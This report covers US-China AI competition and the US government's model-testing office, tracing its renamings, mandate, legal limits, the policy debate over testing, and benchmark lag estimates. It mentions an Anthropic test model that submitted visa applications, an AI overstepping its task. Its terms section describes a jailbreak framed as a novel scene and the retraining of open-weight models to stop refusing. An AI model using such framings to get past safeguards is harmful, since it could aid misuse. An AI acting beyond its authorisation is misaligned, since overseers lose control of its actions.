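# AI competition between the United States and China, and whether a national evaluation body helps prevent strategic disadvantage

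## The US evaluation body and its place in the competition with China

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government office that tests advanced AI models, both American and Chinese. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Trump administration re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it took its current name in autumn 2026.

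The office's core work has changed less than its name. Staff give a model a set of tasks, record what it can do and how easily someone could misuse it, and write up the results. Since 2025 they have also tested Chinese models, which has drawn the office into a debate about competition with China. American officials describe AI as a race between the two countries, and people who accept that description disagree about whether a testing office helps the United States win. Some think a country will get into trouble if it fails to measure its rival's capabilities or check its rival's products for hidden threats. Others think testing takes engineers and time away from winning the race.

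### Some terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how secure it is, or how well its protections work. Much of the dispute concerns evaluations of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score models. The well-known GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. A benchmark score means less if the questions were in the model's training data, so evaluators keep some benchmarks "held-out", or hidden from developers.

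Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model this way in June 2026. Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning the parameters stay on the company's servers and customers send requests and receive answers. A company can withdraw a closed model or cut off a customer, but it cannot recall the parameters of an open-weight model once it has released them.

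Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. If someone asks for instructions for growing a dangerous virus, a model with working safeguards refuses. A jailbreak is a way of wording the request that gets past the safeguards, such as asking for a scene in a novel where a scientist explains the procedure to a student. With open-weight models, anyone who downloads the parameters can also train the model to stop refusing.

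Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can cheaply give the first model some of the second's abilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with its own models, training several small ones on answers from its large R1 model. The small models gained much of R1's skill at mathematics. A developer can do the same to a competitor by buying access to the competitor's model, collecting many answers and training on them. This makes it harder to say who is ahead, because a developer can lose part of its lead by selling access to its model.

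### What the two countries compete over

The competition starts with chips and computing power. Developers train and run large models on tens of thousands of specialized chips at a time. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, legal restrictions on giving goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, to keep the most powerful chips from Chinese buyers, though successive administrations have changed the limits more than once. China has worked to develop its own chips. Developers in both countries use their computing power to build models, then compete for users. Many strong Chinese models are open-weight, so a firm in Jakarta or Nairobi can run one on its own machines without paying the developer, while American companies mostly sell access.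 In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, to promote exports of American AI as a whole package. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* argues that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

Armed forces and intelligence services on both sides want the technology too. Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 directing American security agencies to adopt AI faster, drawing on commercial and open-source systems, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) on national security. The memorandum also orders them to guard frontier models and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries, as GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported. Technical standards, the agreed specifications for how AI systems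 connect, identify themselves or prove that they are secure, attract less attention. A country whose companies already build to the specification that everyone else adopts has a head start in selling. CAISSI's work bears most directly on models and standards, and on users to the extent that a government finding that a product is unsafe deters customers. It plays no part in making chips or deciding who may buy them.

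### From AISI to CAISI

On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". Within days, at the time of the AI Safety Summit in Britain, his administration announced the AI Safety Institute to carry them out. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* also dates the announcement to the summit. In its first form, the institute tested models before release with its British counterpart, drafted guidelines for developers, and took part in an international network of similar bodies. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco.

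Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In June of that year, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI, replacing "safety" in its name with "standards" and "innovation." His department told the new center to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, to examine foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

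America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published on July 23, 2025, made CAISI's mandate more specific. It gave the center the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that make them. It also directed the center to look for weaknesses and hostile influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy, including backdoors, which are hidden functions that let an outsider take control of a system or change its behavior. These assessments were to cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. CAISI was also to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. The center has since tested several models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

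So the competition with China became part of the office's job description, which it had not been in 2023. How large a part is harder to say. In slides for a briefing in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

- the spread of AI through the American economy
- an international environment favorable to American AI
- tracking the competition between the United States and China
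- secure deployment of American AI
- protection of American AI from adversaries

Only one of these is about measuring which country is ahead. The word "safety" does not appear in any of them, but secure deployment overlaps with it, and a center that tests whether a model helps with bioweapons is doing safety work even if the work isn't labeled that way on the slide.

### "Super intelligence" and the third name

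The office's latest renaming came from a change in terminology across the executive branch. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Statutes are exempt because a president cannot reword them by order.

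The day after the signing, NIST revised its general page on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. The testing office followed, and its official NIST page gives its full name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, but the order uses the word more broadly. Giella reports that it covers whatever an existing statute defines as "artificial intelligence", which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. That definition includes spam filters, so CAISSI does not specialize in machines smarter than people, and its new name gives it no new class of systems to test. Dickey pointed out in *AI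 by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. However, it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

Government usage is still inconsistent. NIST's own page for CAISSI links to a "CAISI Assessment" of GLM-5.2. NASA has retitled its 2024 explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* and is still revising the rest of its communications. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, expects Congress to do the same. Anyone following the office through government documents has to search for all three names and both terms.

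### Tests, guidelines and agreements

NIST gives CAISSI six tasks. They repeat the list the Commerce Department issued in June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" where "AI" used to stand, which is the best evidence that the autumn renaming left the mandate alone. The center is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry write voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security
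- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of the competition
- look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- coordinate evaluation methods with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services
- represent American interests abroad, against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for American dominance of international standards

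This is a lot for one office, and the duties are in tension. A tester wants everyone to believe its results, including people in other countries deciding which model to buy, and that is harder if it also advocates for one country's industry. Combining the two roles does not make the tests wrong, but it gives a skeptical foreign reader a reason to ask for the methods and data before accepting a finding against a Chinese competitor.

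As part of its work on guidelines, the center published a draft in November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by February 22, 2027. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from having the model. To measure it, an evaluator can give two similar groups of people the same difficult task, let one group use the model, and compare how far each gets. The comparison matters because a model may output alarming facts that a determined person could have found in a library. If the group with the model does no better, those facts gave little help. NIST also lists publications on the statistics of model evaluations and on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing.

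The Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets access to AI models through agreements with their developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before a model's release. The center also has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI.

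### What it cannot do

CAISI is not a regulator and has no general power to make a company hand over a model, delay a release, pay a fine or withdraw a product. Developers can decline to sign an agreement with the center, and its guidelines are binding only if a law, a contract or another agency makes them so.

The United States came closer to compulsion under the 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and share their safety test results with the government. Trump ended that requirement when he rescinded the order. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models" and widens government oversight of them. That oversight is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licensing or clearance before release. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting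 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the lead on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency rather than to the testing office, and gives NIST a consulting role.

Because the center has no legal powers and relies on consent, it can examine a released Chinese open-weight model more freely than an unreleased American one. Z.ai put GLM-5.2 on the open internet, so the center could test it without permission, but it needs an American company's cooperation to test a model before release. The center has no such access to models that Chinese companies keep private, which are the ones a government worried about surprise would most want to see.

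The center has no legal force, but it has information and a place in the bureaucracy. It can publish findings for customers to act on, and it can pass them to agencies that do have legal powers, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The value of those findings depends on whether anyone acts on them. The arrangement is also easy to undo, because a commerce secretary remade the office in 2025 without an act of Congress and another could do so again.

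### The Super Intelligence Force

CAISSI, an office that runs tests, now works in the same field as a newer and much more senior committee of officials who decide policy. Trump announced the committee, called the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4, 2026, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

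*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period runs to mid-February 2027. At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense and a vice chair of the Force, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

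Much of the Force's work comes from the Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it.

NIST's list of CAISSI's tasks does not mention the Force, so the relationship between them has to be inferred from what each does. Some of their work looks complementary. The center is already instructed to coordinate with the intelligence services and the Defense Department, where Clayton and Michael hold posts, so its test results can reach the people now making policy. The center tests for problems in advance, while the Force's warning system would collect reports of things that have gone wrong.

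Clayton may allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. This could conflict with the role of CAISSI, whose first listed task is helping industry write voluntary standards. The industry body could rely on the center for measurements, or it could write the standards itself and leave the center to comment on them.

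## What strategic disadvantage means, and the two arguments

Whether CAISSI's testing helps the United States avoid strategic disadvantage depends on what that disadvantage would be. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," but the remark leaves open what losing would mean.

A country is at a strategic disadvantage when a rival can gain at its expense in ways the country could otherwise have prevented. Suppose Chinese hackers have a model that finds flaws in an American water utility's software, and the best model the utility can get misses them. The hackers can break in, whereas with an equally good model the utility would have found and fixed the flaws first. The United States is therefore at a disadvantage even if no one attacks.

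Some Chinese gains do not put the United States at a strategic disadvantage under this definition. If researchers use a Chinese model to discover a new antibiotic, China gains prestige, but Americans can take the drug too, so the gain does not come at their expense. And if a Chinese firm wins a contract to build a port because its labor is cheaper, better American AI would not have prevented the loss.

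In AI, a country can be at a disadvantage in five ways:

- Its models are less capable. The rival's best systems can do things that its own cannot, like the hackers' model above.
- Fewer people around the world use its models. Foreign companies and governments build on the rival's models, which brings the rival income and influence.
- Its armed forces and agencies are slower to use AI. Its analysts spend a week on work that the rival's analysts finish in an hour.
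- It is more exposed to attack or theft. Outsiders can steal its models, break into its networks or hide functions in software that it depends on.
- It has less say over standards. Its companies have to rebuild their products to fit specifications that the rival's companies helped write.

A country can be ahead in one of these and behind in another. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years. The United States would be well ahead if only computing power mattered, but according to Brookings, Chinese policymakers care more about making models efficient and getting people to use them.

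### Lost leads and decisive advantages

Strategic disadvantage concerns what one country can do to another, which is different from how far ahead either country's models are. If American models are nine months ahead and Chinese developers close the gap to three months, the United States has lost most of its lead but may still be able to prevent everything it could before. It could also keep the full nine-month lead and become worse off, for instance by guarding its models poorly.

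Debates about AI races also involve a much more extreme idea, a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what is sufficient depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from every attack others could mount. For example, a country with nuclear missiles is hard to dominate even if its AI is poor.

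A country can be at a strategic disadvantage without being close to subjugation. Two rivals can also be at a disadvantage to each other at the same time, one because it lacks chips and the other because its companies are easy to steal from, whereas only one of them could dominate the world. The distinction affects how people judge delays. The blogger pimpale wrote in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes that a sufficiently large lead would let its holder disempower every opponent. Someone who believes that, and thinks the moment is close, will treat a month's delay as potentially fatal, while someone worried about ordinary disadvantages can ask what the delay would achieve.

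### Four test cases

Suppose one country makes the best models but most of the world runs its rival's open ones. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe something close to this in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They think the United States still leads in capability, but cheap open-weight Chinese models are spreading quickly and may entrench Chinese standards. Members of Congress were worried enough to advance a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

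The popularity of Chinese models meets the definition only when it gives China some hold over their users. A firm that runs a Chinese model on its own machines need not send any data to China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives an example of such a hold in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Under its license, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using it commercially. The essay also cites influence over what people read, since Chinese models present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact even when they run on American hardware. A country in this position is at a disadvantage in users, and perhaps in standards, even if its own models top every ranking.

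Theft produces a different mismatch, because it leaves the American model as good as before but puts the United States at a clear disadvantage in exposure. If Chinese spies copy the parameters of the best American model, China can use it against American networks, or search it for weaknesses in a system that American agencies rely on. Better security would have prevented both. Distillation is a milder version of the same thing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Just Security. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China is short of capital, talent and semiconductors and so competes increasingly by illegitimate means. If that is right, building faster helps less than it seems to, because the follower can take part of whatever the leader builds.

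If the United States and China slowed AI development by the same amount, neither could do anything to the other that it could not do before. Both would wait longer for new medicines, which is a real harm but not a strategic disadvantage. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to stop competing for technical supremacy and slow down together. Garekar reported that Amodei thought one company acting alone would not be enough and wanted negotiations with China. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, which is a good objection to slowing down alone but a weak one to slowing down together.

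An agreement to stop training larger models could apply equally to both countries and still favor one of them, because both would remain free to spread the models they already have. If China is better at adoption, it would gain ground during the pause.

Finally, a country can develop the best AI models while its government is unable to use them. Suppose an American company has the best model in the world but no one has cleared it for classified networks, while Chinese planning staffs already use a weaker one. The United States would then be at a disadvantage despite its lead, and a still better model would not help. Testing might help, because officials may want evidence before they let a model handle secret data. According to NIST (2026), the agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026 allow for testing in classified environments. But an extra round of tests could also delay the military's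 use of a model.

### The argument for a public evaluator

The argument that a body like CAISSI helps the United States has four premises:

1. The United States can avert some strategic disadvantages if it sees them in time.
2. A public evaluator sees things that companies and intelligence agencies do not.
3. The government acts on what the evaluator finds.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of the evaluations.

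Timing matters in the first premise because some of these losses are permanent. Nobody can recall a model once it has been stolen or its weights have been released. The second premise depends on access and publication. A company knows its own models well but has little reason to tell the government, or its competitors, everything it finds. Intelligence agencies may know a lot about foreign models, but a hospital choosing software cannot read their reports. CAISI could publish its findings, and it also had unusual access. NIST said developers frequently gave it models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these models shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards.

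Much of the support has come from industry. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized a letter asking Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law. More than 60 organizations signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin. ITI and ARI (2024) argued that the alternative was to "risk letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology". In July of that year, more than 45 organizations had made much the same case in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee publicized. TechNet (2024), another trade association, wanted the institute to focus on measurement science so that American experts could argue for American standards abroad.

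These letters are mainly about standards, and their signatories did not claim that a testing office would make American models more capable. Brookings published a related argument that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that abolishing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

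Support for CAISI has lasted through the change of administration. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening it as part of a federal framework for frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Later that month the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say what the right figure was, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

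Supporters are less sure of the premise that the government acts on the findings. Just Security's essay, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. The request for direct advice suggests that officials aren't hearing enough from the center now.

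### The argument against

The opposing argument also has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI depends on speed.
2. A public evaluator costs American developers time, talent or freedom.
3. Chinese developers bear no comparable cost.
4. The United States can get the benefits of evaluation by other means.

If all four premises are true, the evaluator slows only one of the two competitors and gives that country nothing it could not have had anyway. The argument needs the premise about China because, if testing delayed Chinese models just as much, both countries would lose something but neither would be at a disadvantage.

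Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made this case in 2024 when the Senate Commerce Committee took up the bill to make the institute permanent. He was more concerned about startups than about delays at large companies. He argued that big AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud a new bureaucracy that protects them from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. He said the result would be "driving real innovation across the Pacific to China", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. MeriTalk reported that he also called the institute "radical" and said White House officials and big technology companies controlled it.

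On this view, the industry letters are evidence against the institute. An October opinion piece in National Review, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), called them "classic regulatory capture". The warning about motives is fair, since a company with thousands of employees can handle a round of testing more easily than a company with twelve. But regulatory capture does not explain all the signatures, because universities, public-interest groups and small companies also signed the October letter. Voluntary tests of the most advanced models also place few burdens on a startup that has no such model.

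Trump heard the argument in May 2026, when he was about to sign an early version of Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called him on the morning of the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump canceled the signing about three hours before it was due. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he signed the final order on June 2 without a ceremony.

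Sacks has also argued that the country can get the benefits of testing in other ways. When Amodei called for a joint slowdown, Sacks replied that a company frightened by its unreleased models could hold them back, and he told such companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that companies already have a strong reason to be careful because they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

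Others would move the work elsewhere. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, according to a Just Security essay on regulating Chinese models. Officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner want the commerce and state secretaries to send Congress a yearly assessment of Chinese chips, data centers and models, IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reported. Their assessment might not replace the evaluator, because the commerce secretary would need somebody to test the models, and the office that does so is in the Commerce Department.

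### Where the two sides disagree

Hardly anyone disputes that the United States should stay ahead of China, or that it can avert some dangers if it spots them early. In the speech attacking the institute, Cruz named cybersecurity vulnerabilities as a risk worth guarding against now. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, defended a light-touch approach to AI but said this did not mean doing nothing.

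Much of the dispute is about what a testing office might become. CAISI cannot block a model, and the draft order that Trump refused to sign in May expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, opposes any requirement for government approval before release, arguing that officials would use it to extract political concessions, but supports CAISI's continued voluntary testing of frontier models.

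Opponents do have some reason to fear licensing, however. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants mandatory vetting and no public release for models that fail. Shortly before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters also asked the president to require tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the voluntary order, but they concede that a voluntary program can become the template for a compulsory one. An opponent can therefore accept that today's tests are cheap and still object to them. Whether that objection is reasonable depends on how likely Congress or a future president is to make the tests compulsory, which test results cannot show.

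The present drawback is easier to investigate. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day review before release, the longest under discussion in May, would make a participating company put out its model later than one that stayed out of the program. They also cite a doubt raised by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, an office with a small staff could develop a backlog of reviews.

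Even Loesel, who generally opposes regulation, disputes the claim that China bears no such burden. Loesel notes that the Chinese government has required security assessments and registration for public AI services since 2023, and that regulators came to withhold approval until a model also satisfied them politically. Chinese developers therefore also face a government reviewer, and theirs has the power to refuse approval.

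The two sides also tend to have different disadvantages in mind. Supporters of the evaluator talk mostly about standards, customers and security, while opponents talk mostly about how fast American models improve. Both could be right, since testing might make American products easier to sell and harder to attack but slightly delay the next model. Someone would then have to decide whether the benefits outweighed the delay.

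Opponents rarely challenge the premise that the government acts on what it learns, although it may be the easiest to attack. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue only days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the ban, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If officials ignore the results, developers still lose the time they spent on the tests.

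## Measuring how far Chinese models are behind

Both sides of the argument assume that American AI models are better than Chinese ones. The US government's testing center, CAISI, estimates the gap in months. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). Other evaluators' estimates range from three to ten months.

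These figures are capability lags, meaning the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that scores about as well. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese company matches it in July, the lag is six months. Deciding what counts as a match is hard because no two models have the same strengths.

### From test scores to months

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains, alongside American models including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved.

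| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
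| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

The cyber benchmark has 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and V4's score is estimated from a subset of them. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in published software, and PortBench tests whether it can rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are also held out, although a few outside parties may have seen those tasks.

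A plain average of these percentages would be a poor summary. V4 and GPT-5.5 look almost level in mathematics partly because the tests are too easy to distinguish them, with both models getting nearly everything right. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a technique from school examinations, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty at the same time.

Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

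p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, x is zero and the model solves the task half the time. The probability approaches one as capability rises above difficulty, and zero as it falls below. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI found the capabilities θ and difficulties δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model doesn't have to take all 16 benchmarks, because the tasks it shares with other models are enough to place it on the scale.

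CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight in the fit, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Without that rule, the 285 hacking puzzles would far outweigh the 30 OTIS-AIME problems, and the result would mostly measure hacking ability.

The capabilities are then converted to a point scale similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of success. These odds are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, so a model that solves a task 75% of the time has odds of three to one. In the formula above, the odds equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so the better model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task.

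GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 scored 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. On an easier one that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 99% of the time, a difference few people would notice. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the two errors are independent, the factor of 14 could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

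To convert score gaps into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. For each country, it keeps only the frontier models, those that beat everything developers in that country had released before, and fits a straight trend line to them by least squares. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is the number of months between the American line reaching a given score and the Chinese line reaching it. V4 came out in April 2026 and scored about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

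Scores are comparable only within one fit of the model. CAISI refitted the model for its next report with a different set of benchmarks, so V4's score of 800 can't be compared with scores from any other edition. The estimated lag in months is more comparable across editions, though changing the tests can also change it.

### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.3

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. One American model also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance. The evaluation did not estimate the gap in months.

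V3.1 was already close to GPT-5 on book knowledge. In a table that CAISI (2025) published that December, it scored 89.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, against GPT-5's 89.8%, but 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5%. The table was part of an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on November 6. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That judgment fits Cybench, where the two models scored the same, better than CVE-Bench, another cyber test, where the score rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark, but in software engineering it scored below Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May.

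By the time of V4, the price comparison had reversed. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price and found only one candidate, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where the two could be compared, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. The result varies by task because the two companies price tokens (fragments of text) differently. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for each new token the model reads, but less for each token it writes and much less for text it has already processed.

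V4 is much cheaper to use than large American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. These figures are based on advertised prices, and the cost of running a model may differ.

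CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release in June. It was six months behind overall, matching GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and four months behind in cyber, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February.

Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private benchmark, the model scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and did no better than V4.

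The measured gap narrowed from eight months in May to six in July, but some of that improvement could come from a change of tests. The July results cover four domains instead of five. They leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, and add a second cyber benchmark.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American governments, through UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main test is ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a flawed version of the software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

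Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, where the attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

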